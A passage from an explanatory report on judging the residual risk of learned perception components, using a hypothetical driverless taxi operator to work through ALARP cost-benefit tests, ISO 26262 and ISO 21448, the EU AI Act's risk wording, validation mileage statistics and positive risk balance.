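| 60% | £3.75 million | 0.53 | Must fit it |

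The result changes at about 11%, and the engineers do not know whether the true figure is above or below that. The result depends as much on the disproportion factor as on the estimate. With Locke's factor of 10 for higher public risks, the operator would have to fit the sensor for any estimate in the range.

An estimate this wide would be unusual for a stronger bracket, because engineers can calculate its effect from loads and materials. But the sensor's benefit depends on how often the cameras miss someone. The estimate can also go out of date within a month, if a new detector misses fewer people at night or misses different people.

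This uncertainty hurts whichever side has the burden of proof. An injured pedestrian suing for negligence would struggle to prove that the sensor was worth its price. Under the 1974 Act, the operator has to prove its case, and claiming that it could not tell whether the sensor was worthwhile is a poor defence if it made little effort to find out.

### What a claim for a learned component needs

To claim that its detector's risk is ALARP, the operator needs a list of possible improvements, an estimate of what each would achieve, and good practice to compare them with. The list might look like this, again with illustrative figures.

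| Improvement | Five-year cost | Serious collisions averted | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label more images of wheelchair users | £200,000 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Stop serving hospital areas at night | £1.5 million | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fit the second sensor | £2 million | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Run a second, separately trained model | £900,000 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

Closing the hospital areas costs the operator fares, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts lost profit as part of the sacrifice weighed against the risk. The second model looks like a weak safeguard because two models trained on similar images tend to miss the same people.

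The operator cannot assess each improvement in the table separately, because their effects overlap. If the new images prevent one of the collisions that the sensor would have averted, the sensor's contribution falls to 1.5 collisions and its ratio rises to 2.7. The operator should still fit the sensor, but the ratio is now only just low enough to justify it. A company that wanted to avoid buying the sensor could make other improvements first to raise the sensor's ratio.

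Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, worked through such claims in template safety arguments for Britain's defence research laboratory. Machine learning does not change the basic method, which is to identify the possible controls and adopt the practicable ones. The controls they consider include ensembles of models and a separate monitor that can overrule the learned component. They note that operating procedures are harder to use as a control when no human can take over, and that some measures are clearly impracticable, such as driving millions of test miles to reduce uncertainty about the risk.

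A risk assessment requires the probability of a dangerous failure on the road, but a detector's developers report its accuracy on a test set or the confidence score it attaches to each answer. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to convert either measure into that probability.

There is also little established good practice. When they wrote, there were few standards for autonomous systems and little experience showing that following them produced safe products. A company could comply with every available document and still be unsure whether it had done enough.

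### Common misreadings

Engineers often argue that a system's risk is ALARP because they have reduced the risk from each hazard to that level. In *Interpreting ALARP*, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement found this argument in real safety cases from several industries, usually with no justification for the inference from individual hazards to the whole system. They list ways this inference can fail.

A remedy for one hazard may worsen another. On a submarine, for example, a measure against fire may make drowning more likely. A taxi operator could make its detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer pedestrians, but the taxis would then brake more often for shadows and plastic bags, and other cars would hit them from behind.

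Shared costs cause the opposite error. Suppose that labelling a set of night images would cost £1.2 million and prevent half a serious collision each with pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders. The cost is 4.8 times the benefit for any one of these hazards but only 1.6 times the benefit for all three, so an operator who assessed each hazard separately could reject the work every time. This matters particularly for learned components, since better training data rarely helps with only one hazard.

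Menon and colleagues therefore apply the test to complete designs. In a slightly rearranged form, a design with risk R and cost C is ALARP if no alternative, with lower risk R′ and cost C′, is either cheaper or satisfies

(R − R′) / (C′ − C) > f

where f is the smallest reduction in risk per pound that still obliges a company to pay. If a serious collision counts as £500,000 and the disproportion factor is 3, then f is one collision per £1.5 million. The sensor averts one per £800,000, so a design without it fails the test.

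Several designs may satisfy the ALARP principle but distribute the risk differently. The operator might cut everyone's risk a little, or concentrate on wheelchair users, who face the most. Menon and colleagues call the first "fairness in improvement" and the second "fairness in outcome", and the principle does not specify which to choose.

They also distinguish reducing a risk from becoming more confident about it. Another month of testing leaves the taxis as dangerous as before, but it may show that the risk is lower or higher than the engineers thought. There is no agreement on whether an ALARP argument should use the expected risk or a pessimistic estimate. That choice could determine the outcome for the sensor, because the ratio ranges from 0.53 to 6.4.

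### A worked case with weld radiographs

The most detailed attempt to calculate ALARP for a learned model comes from Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, a group that includes two HSE staff. They define a model's risk as the average cost of the decisions that follow from its outputs:

Risk = sum of [P(situation) × P(output, given the situation) × cost of the resulting decision]

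A company can calculate the same quantity for its existing practice and see which is lower. If nobody acts on a model's outputs, the model has no risk in this sense, however inaccurate it is.

Their example is the inspection of steel welds by X-ray. An image classifier sorts each radiograph into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small gas holes) or lack of penetration (weld metal that does not fill the joint). They compare three options. An inspector can examine every image at £350 per image, the company can rely on the model alone, or, in a hybrid, the inspector can check only the images the model marks as cracking or lack of penetration. They assume the inspector never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic but holds the model to a high standard.

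They tested the classifier on 246 radiographs. It passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound, and none of the 60 with lack of penetration. Their Bayesian method still gives a nonzero error rate for lack of penetration, because it starts with a count of one image in each of the four classes and then adds the test results. The estimated chance of passing such a weld as sound is (0 + 1) / (60 + 4), or 1 in 64. A failure costs about £97,500 on average in their model, so this chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each weld with that defect.

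| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The inspector is better for every kind of defective weld and the hybrid is better for sound ones, so the choice depends on the proportion of welds that are sound. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

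The same method can estimate how much further testing is worth. For 100 radiographs of welds with lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. Di Francesco and colleagues treat the model's risk as ALARP when further testing would cost more than it is worth.

The taxi operator could use this method to decide how much testing to buy. Suppose its engineers think the sensor's true figure is equally likely to be 5% or 60%, and multiply benefits by three to allow for gross disproportion. Without more information, they should fit the sensor. A trial that revealed the true figure would have a 50% chance of showing that it was 5%, in which case they would avoid spending £2 million for £937,500 of weighted benefit. The trial is therefore worth up to half the difference, or about £530,000.

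However, the paper's stopping point is too lenient as a test of ALARP, because it is set where cost exceeds benefit, which is the limit in the Hand formula and not the one in *Edwards*. In the paper's example, counting the cost of failures three times raises the share of welds that must be sound for the hybrid to be acceptable from 84.5% to about 94%. The calculation also requires the frequency of each situation and assumes that the test images resemble future ones. A construction company may have good records of its welds, but the taxi operator has no comparable count of everything its cars will meet.

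### Advice to the nuclear regulator

ONR has been working out how to apply ALARP to machine learning for several years. In *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard advised ONR that its safety principles were sound but that the supporting guidance needed interpretation. ONR expects operators to understand their sites' safety systems, and Adelard asked what this could mean when nobody can follow a model's decisions step by step. ONR also expects safety software to be tested comprehensively, which is difficult to define when the possible inputs are all the images a camera might record.

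A shortage of good practice has been a persistent problem. After a trial project in 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency reported "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI (quoted in World Nuclear News, *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*). ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), on a second project, lists several guidance documents that now exist but says that good practice is still emerging and not yet proven in extensive use.

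The second project looked at two proposed uses, one of which was again inspecting weld radiographs. The model would have to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, which is the industry's current standard. A radiographer would review every image with such a defect and a sample of those the model cleared. The other proposal included sorting radioactive waste. That model detected about 80% of the relevant items, while the existing manual process sends nothing to the wrong place. A separate gamma detector would check the items the model picked out, but the operator would still need a way to deal with those the model missed.

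ONR concluded that established methods of risk assessment still work for systems that contain AI. It also identified a weakness that applies to any learned component. When the requirements are incomplete, assessors find it harder to say what counts as a failure. ONR wants companies to compare AI with the alternatives over a system's whole life, but admits that there is often little real-world data for this. It suggests starting with stricter controls than may be necessary and relaxing them as evidence accumulates. These findings come from a research project and are not a formal regulatory position.

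In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard later advised analysing the whole system before the AI component. Its advice mostly excludes models that keep learning while in use, because a company would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which is unlikely to be feasible. An ALARP claim would then cover one fixed version of a model, and the taxi operator would have to review its claim at every update.

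### The EU AI Act's limit on residual risk

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, also limits the risk that may remain in a "high-risk" system, but it does not use the ALARP test. The European Commission's original draft required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that this did not allow developers to consider cost and so gave them no principled point at which to stop, since they can always add another safeguard.

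They supported this with the history of medical devices, where European law already used the same phrase. An international standard had treated it as similar to ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European version of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, certifiers accepted "state of the art" precautions as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. But the official definition of that term was vague, and it seemed to mean little more than current good industry practice.

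Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which explicitly referred to reasonableness. The final Act includes only some of that language.

| | Commission's draft (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
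| Risks covered | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Only those that design, development or technical information may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate |

Article 9 of the final Act also requires "appropriate and targeted" measures, and Article 8 requires developers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A developer can therefore argue that cost affects whether a measure is appropriate or a risk can reasonably be mitigated. But the Act does not mention cost in the test itself, and it has no equivalent of gross disproportion.

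The taxis would not fall directly under Article 9. The Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval laws, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. For systems that Article 9 covers, the Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products such as lifts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the binding dates depend on the outcome of that proposal.

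The criticism of the draft still applies to much of the final text. "Technically feasible" is close to "physically possible", the phrase that the court in *Edwards* distinguished from "reasonably practicable". Read literally, it would require the second sensor whether it cost £2 million or £200 million. The standard is even harder to apply to training, because developers can nearly always collect more images or train a larger model. They will need another way to decide when to stop, and will most likely do what the rest of the industry does. Hand refused to accept that defence from the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper*.

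## Absence of unreasonable risk in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Two international standards record much of the car industry's good practice. ISO 26262, on functional safety, deals with hazards from faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), deals with hazards from a system that works as built but is inadequate for the situation. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk.

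### The definitions in ISO 26262

Koopman and Widen lay out the definitions in the 2018 edition as a chain, in which each term leads to the next.

| Term | Meaning in ISO 26262 |
|---|---|
| Safety | Absence of unreasonable risk |
| Unreasonable risk | Risk judged unacceptable in a certain context according to "valid societal moral concepts" |
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
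| Harm | Physical injury or damage to people |
| Hazard | Potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour |
| Malfunctioning behaviour | A failure, or behaviour that departs from the design intent |

The definitions in ISO 26262 contain no numbers, so someone has to decide what risk society's moral concepts allow. Most safety engineering treats any potential source of harm as a hazard, but ISO 26262 counts only those caused by a malfunction, meaning a departure from what the designers intended.

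In practice, engineers list the hazards and reduce the risk from each until none is unreasonable on its own. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up these risks or checking how unrelated hazards affect each other. Menon and colleagues found the same gap in ALARP arguments.

### Integrity levels

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4, according to how likely people are to be in the situation. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

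The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Low combinations get no ASIL and are labelled "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full table of 36 combinations, which gives the same results as adding up the three numbers.

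| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | QM |

For example, if a door opens while a taxi is moving at 40 miles an hour, the passenger may fall out and die (S3). Taxis carry passengers at that speed every day (E4), and nobody can stop the fall (C3). The total is 10, so the door lock needs level D. If the door could open only at walking pace, the injuries would probably be light (S1) and the level would be B.

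For software, the level determines which methods engineers should use. One of these is graceful degradation, which keeps a system running with reduced functions after a fault. ISO 26262 recommends it at levels A and B, and highly recommends it at C and D. The standard highly recommends independent parallel channels only at D.

The controllability scale works best when a driver can brake or steer to avoid harm. Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to higher integrity levels as drivers become less able to help. In a driverless taxi, many events that would rate C1 or C2 in an ordinary car become C3, which raises the integrity level by one or two steps.

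### Missing a pedestrian without a fault

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian even when none of its parts is faulty. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested three 2023 SUVs by driving them at night, at 25 miles an hour, towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The tests varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. In some trials the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a walking person.

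*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed in tests run by IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute, at the level of crosswalk lighting that the US government recommends.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

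The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the strips under any lighting. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human shape. Three cars and one dummy are a small sample, and these systems assist a driver instead of replacing one. Newer cars do better at night. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the motoring organisation AAA found such systems avoided pedestrians at night 60% of the time in 2025, up from zero in 2019. High-visibility clothing still had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

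Suppose the taxi's detector has the same weakness even though the cameras work, the chip calculates correctly, and the model runs as trained. ISO 26262 is of little help here because, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains, it "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a system depart from that functionality.

The designers intended the taxi to detect pedestrians, so a miss could be called a malfunction. ISO accepts that such weaknesses could count as systematic faults, meaning faults built into the design, but covers them separately because they need different measures. This makes sense for a learned detector, which has no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers have to find out when it misses people, and then change the training data, the sensors or the places where the taxi drives.

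### The 2017 analysis

Salay and colleagues described the mismatch between ISO 26262 and machine learning five years before ISO published ISO 21448. The process in ISO 26262 assumes that engineers fully specify each component and check every refinement against the specification. A learned component has only a training set instead of a specification, and training does not serve as a check. Because the algorithm fits the model to the training examples, the model's agreement with them is not evidence that it will handle other cases correctly.

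"An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" assessed whether the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 listed for individual software units would work on a learned component. About 40% did not apply. For instance, a rule against reusing variable names is irrelevant to a neural network. Engineers could adapt some others, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read through the code together. Most of the techniques that carried over unchanged, such as testing values at the edges of the permitted range, do not depend on how the component works internally. The 40% is a rough measure of the problem because it counts every technique equally.

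Salay and colleagues argued that people understand categories like "pedestrian" partly through examples, so rules alone may never define them, and machine learning may be the only way to build a detector. They proposed that ISO require complete specifications only where these are possible. For perception, they suggested partial specifications, requirements for training data, and backup measures such as a second detector trained on different images.

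They also advised ISO not to encourage end-to-end systems, in which a single model turns sensor data into steering commands. Engineers normally assess a system one part at a time, but any parts that form inside such a model can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data.

### Components with no integrity level

Engineers can wrongly take a QM rating to mean that a component needs no safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software decides whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for one, the car may offer the feature there, and could then leave its lane and hit another vehicle. They rate this event S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the function is QM and has no safety goal.

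Under ISO 21448, however, engineers must examine a hazard further if it could injure somebody and people cannot generally control it (S and C both above zero). They cannot dismiss a hazard at this stage because the situation is rare, since they consider exposure only later, when they estimate the remaining risk. A hazard rated S2 and C2 that received a QM rating under ISO 26262 therefore still needs a full evaluation.

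Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without demonstrating it, that the risk in their example is above the acceptable limit. The example therefore shows that a QM component may need a SOTIF analysis, but it does not establish that this component is dangerous. They then derive requirements for the software using ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

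ISO 21448 keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk and safety but covers a different cause of harm, the functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a performance limit of the technology. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification omits them. A camera that cannot see into a low sun has a performance limit. Either weakness takes effect only when a triggering condition occurs, such as an uncommon sign or a sunset.

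In a learned component, a gap in the specification is hard to distinguish from a limit of the model's performance. If a detector misses people wearing reflective strips because its training images included none, the cause could be either, since the images served as a specification. Engineers follow the same process in both cases.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists by number.

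| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in daylight | Area 2: fog that hides people from the cameras |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd hat that makes no difference | Area 3: reflective strips, before anyone has tested them |

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. A hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when they discover it, and then to area 1 when they change the system to handle it safely.

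### One pedestrian through the whole process

A road worker might cross a street at night in dark clothes with reflective strips. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's nine-stage process.

The taxi operator's engineers first specify the system and its operational design domain, which includes lit city streets at night. In the second stage, they identify a hazardous behaviour, failing to brake for a pedestrian in the taxi's path, and rate it S3 and C3. The behaviour therefore needs an acceptance criterion, and they adopt the operator's limit of one serious pedestrian collision per 20 million miles. ISO 21448 allows several justifications for such a limit, including ALARP and comparison with existing traffic.

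In the third stage they look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Their list includes rain, low sun, umbrellas and people crouching, but nobody thinks of reflective strips. In the fourth stage they modify the system where its response is inadequate, adding training images of people with umbrellas. In the fifth they plan the tests.

The sixth stage covers known scenarios. The taxi passes every test, but none of the dummies wears reflective strips, so the road worker is still in area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). Kidd and Spivey warn that testing organisations' use of standard dummies may encourage companies to design their algorithms too narrowly.

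In the seventh stage the engineers look for unknown hazards by driving on real streets with a safety driver. One night a taxi approaches the worker at 30 miles an hour and needs about 20 metres to stop, but the detector recognises her only at 12 metres. The safety driver has already braked, and nobody is hurt. Reflective strips are now a known hazard in area 2.

The engineers go back to the third stage and find that almost none of their training images show reflective clothing at night. They could retrain the detector, add a radar, or keep the taxis away from roadworks after dark. They retrain it and repeat the known-scenario tests with several patterns of strips. The retrained detector recognises the dummy at 45 metres.

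In the eighth stage, reviewers consider all the evidence and recommend for or against release. The ninth lasts as long as the taxis are in service. The operator has to monitor them for new hazards and check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. Four months after release, the operator learns from its records that taxis are braking late for cyclists with reflective ankle bands, and the engineers return to the third stage again.

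### How many miles are enough

The track tests show that the new detector can handle reflective strips, but they do not show how it handles conditions that nobody has discovered. To cover those conditions, engineers turn the acceptance criterion into a validation target, which sets the distance the taxis must drive and the maximum number of collisions they may have over that distance.

The usual calculation assumes that collisions happen independently and at a constant rate. A fleet exactly at the operator's limit would expect m collisions in m × 20 million miles, and its chance of having none is

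e^(−m)

The test should be long enough that a fleet this dangerous would pass no more than 5% of the time. The formula gives 5% when m is about 3.0, so the fleet must drive 60 million miles without a serious pedestrian collision. If the test allows one collision, the chance of passing is

e^(−m) × (1 + m)

This reaches 5% when m is about 4.74, or 95 million miles.

| Serious collisions allowed | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 taxis |
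|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 million | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 95 million | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 126 million | 2.5 years |

An operator will not have 1,000 taxis on the road before release. With 50 test cars each covering the same distance, 60 million miles would take 24 years.

"95% confidence" means that a fleet worse than the limit would pass at most one time in 20, not that a fleet which passes has a 95% chance of being safe enough. The test also fails many fleets that meet the limit. A fleet twice as safe as the limit requires has only a 22% chance of driving 60 million miles without a serious collision, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

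The operator must also choose its test in advance. Suppose it plans for 60 million miles, has one collision, and decides to continue to 95 million. A fleet exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this kind of test therefore does not allow extensions, and an operator that fails has to start again.

Betschinske and colleagues also note that ISO 21448 does not require any particular level of confidence. The standard's worked example uses 67%. That level would cut the operator's test from 60 million miles to 22 million, but a fleet exactly at the limit would then pass one time in three. At 99%, the test would be 92 million miles. They warn that lowering the confidence without a good reason could look like negligence and would conflict with ALARP.

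### What retraining does to the evidence

These calculations assume a constant collision rate, but retraining can change the rate. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different model even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments. If the operator installs a new detector after completing its 60 million miles, the strong evidence it gathered is about the version it replaced.

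If the operator installs a new detector every month, each version drives about 4.2 million miles. If a version has no serious collisions in that distance, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its serious collision rate is below one per 1.4 million miles. Human drivers in the example have one per 10 million miles, so a month without serious collisions does not even show that the taxis are as safe as human drivers.

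The operator will want to reuse some evidence from the old version. Companies commonly do this by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. Replay suits a pedestrian detector fairly well, because engineers can run both versions on the same recordings and look for people whom only the old one found. But it covers only situations that the fleet has recorded, and it cannot show how people would have reacted if the taxi had moved differently. Betschinske and colleagues add that replay itself has to be validated, and that a hardware change, such as moving a camera, makes a full road test necessary again.

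### Attempts to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving and concluded that no alternative can fully replace road testing, even though their funder, the supplier Continental, would presumably benefit from shorter tests.

One approach is to count dangerous behaviour instead of collisions, because it is more common. Suppose that when the detector misses someone, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the person is in the taxi's path, a 1 in 2 chance that nobody can then avoid the collision, and a 1 in 5 chance that the collision is serious. One miss in 100 then causes a serious collision, so the limit of one serious collision per 20 million miles becomes one miss per 200,000 miles, which the operator can test in 600,000 miles. The new limit depends on the three probabilities being accurate. If one miss in 25 causes a serious collision, a fleet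 that just meets it has four times as many serious collisions as the operator allows.

Engineers can also split the behaviour into parts. They could measure on ordinary roads how often taxis meet people wearing reflective strips, and on a test track how often the detector misses them. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence. This can save a lot of driving, but only for triggering conditions already identified.

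The operator could instead use Bayesian statistics, starting with a "prior", a description of what it believes about the collision rate before the test, and updating it with the results. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the operator still needs 60 million miles. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, it needs about 38 million, but only because that prior gives more weight to very low rates from the start. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian methods does not by itself justify a shorter test. The operator could base its prior on experience with earlier versions, but there is no standard method for this, and even a small change to the software can make that experience misleading.

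Extreme value analysis seems more promising. It estimates the rate of collisions from the pattern of near misses, which are much more common. In studies of human driving, it needed far less data than counting collisions, and its estimates agreed with accident statistics. However, the estimates depend heavily on how engineers measure a near miss. A detector that fails to detect a pedestrian may not record the near miss, so engineers would have to measure near misses with something other than the detector.

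Many researchers expect testing to rely increasingly on selected scenarios, often in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for how many scenarios are enough, and no agreed way to convert them into miles. Simulated sensors are not yet realistic enough to fully replace real ones.

### The heavy tail

The main criticism of the process concerns area 3. Philip Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a company may never reach acceptable safety by repeatedly driving until something goes wrong and then fixing it. Rare events may have a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds that they add up to a large risk, even though each is too rare to show up in testing.

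Two hypothetical fleets each have one serious collision per 10 million miles, or five a year. In the first, the risk comes from ten triggering conditions, each causing one collision per 100 million miles. In the second, it comes from 10,000 conditions, each causing one per 100 billion miles. After a year, each company has found and fixed five of its conditions. The first has halved its collision rate and meets the operator's limit, while the second has reduced its rate by 0.05%.

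Real streets may be more like the second case. Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that rare events are often new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is directing traffic, and the car should not move until the sign changes. He also argues that rarity in the training data matters, rather than rarity on the street. Reflective strips are common at roadworks but may be almost absent from a detector's training data.

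Koopman adds that retraining may not fix even the problems a company knows about, and cites attempts to train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior harder to remove, though he calls this speculation. It remains uncertain how heavy the tail of rare events is in practice, and he relies more on argument and examples than on measurement.

ISO 21448 partly addresses this problem because it requires a company to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion, not to find every such scenario. A 60-million-mile test counts collisions from any cause, including causes no one anticipated. The two fleets above would have the same chance of passing, so a heavy tail does not make the test invalid.

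The company has to leave the system unchanged while it measures, because every fix produces a new version with little evidence behind it. But leaving the system unchanged for 60 million miles means keeping faults that the company knows how to correct. Few companies would do that, and a court would probably disapprove of one that did.

Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 presumes engineers can write specifications complete enough to remove unreasonable risk before deployment. The standard also relies on field monitoring to find what testing missed, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

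Koopman proposes that vehicles recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation and ask a remote human for help. This could work for a taxi stopped at a confusing set of roadworks. It would not help the road worker, because a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and a taxi at 30 miles an hour covers 20 metres in a second and a half. Learned models also tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the taxi might not ask for help.

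ISO is in the early stages of developing a second edition of ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*). It registered the project on 14 October 2025 and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The scope listed for the new edition is still the same as in 2022. ISO is also revising the part of ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*) that defines the standard's vocabulary, including "unreasonable risk". A draft of that part was at the working stage in March 2026.

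## Positive risk balance and what an average leaves out

Positive risk balance is the best-known of the comparisons with existing traffic that ISO 21448 accepts. It requires a new system to cause less harm overall than what it replaces. It suits learned components because people can apply it to crash records without a specification.

Positive risk balance comes from an ethics commission that advised the German transport ministry in 2017. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote its rule that governments should not license automated driving unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If a system passes this test, the commission accepts the risks that technology cannot yet remove. German carmakers in particular have adopted the rule as their main guide to acceptable safety.

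### Three comparisons and three limits

ISO 21448 also lists two related principles. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares a new system with an established system of the same kind. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) contrasts it with positive risk balance, which compares an automated vehicle with a modern car driven by a human.

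Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), engineers compare a system's risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group, that of older children, rather than with the risk from other vehicles. Railway engineers have traditionally put this rate at about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. They allow one technical system to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

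These principles set very different limits for the taxi operator. Suppose a rival's established driverless service has one serious pedestrian collision per 25 million miles on the same streets. As before, the city has a million residents, one serious collision in five is fatal, and the 2,000 residents who use wheelchairs account for a tenth of the deaths.

| Principle | Comparison | Serious pedestrian collisions allowed in 50 million miles |
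|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Human drivers | Fewer than 5 |
| GAMAB | The rival's service | 2 |
| MEM, for an average resident | Natural death rate | 50 |
| MEM, for a wheelchair user | Natural death rate | 1 |

The operator's limit of 2.5 satisfies positive risk balance but not GAMAB. MEM limits the risk to each person. It is extremely lenient for the average resident because a small fleet's collisions are spread over a whole city. For wheelchair users, MEM is the strictest of the four criteria, and the operator's limit does not meet it.

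GAMAB could also apply to retraining, since the obvious baseline for a new detector is the one it replaces. But a month of driving produces far too few collisions to show which version is better.

### Where the human benchmark comes from

The basic calculation is simple. Betschinske and colleagues take it from an example in ISO 21448, where the average distance between human collisions is

B = M / A

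M is the total distance people drive in a year and A is the number of collisions. If drivers in the operator's city cover 8 billion miles and have 800 serious pedestrian collisions, B is 8 billion divided by 800, or 10 million miles. The standard suggests using a high estimate of M and a low estimate of A, which makes the benchmark stricter. A company can then multiply B by a safety factor. The operator's limit of one collision per 20 million miles uses a factor of 2.

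The right size for the factor is a matter of opinion. Koopman and Widen cite a survey-based paper by Liu and colleagues, in which people might tolerate a system four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one that is a hundred times as safe. For the taxis, a hundredfold improvement would mean one serious pedestrian collision in 20 years.

The benchmark can vary by as much as these safety factors, depending on the roads. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Suppose human drivers in another city have one serious collision per 5 million miles in the centre and one per 20 million in the suburbs, and drive the same distance in both. Their average is one per 8 million. A fleet that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs and has one per 10 million beats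 that average, but human drivers on the same mix of streets would have only about one per 15 million.

Reporting gaps distort the comparison in the other direction. Waymo, which publishes its own crash comparison, cites an official estimate that American drivers do not report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Companies with automated vehicles have had to report even trivial contacts. Comparing raw counts would therefore make automated vehicles look much worse than they are.

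Comparisons with human drivers also depend on whether the rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Crashes in police records involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so there are far fewer crashes per mile than crashed vehicles per mile. A company that counts each of its vehicles in a crash has to count human-driven vehicles the same way, or its fleet will look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are counted. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Removing them would give a stricter benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. The average driver also has an old car. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new vehicle's automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes but its automated driver offsets part of that benefit by causing others.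 The vehicle is still safer than the average car, but it would be safer with a person driving it.

### Waymo's record

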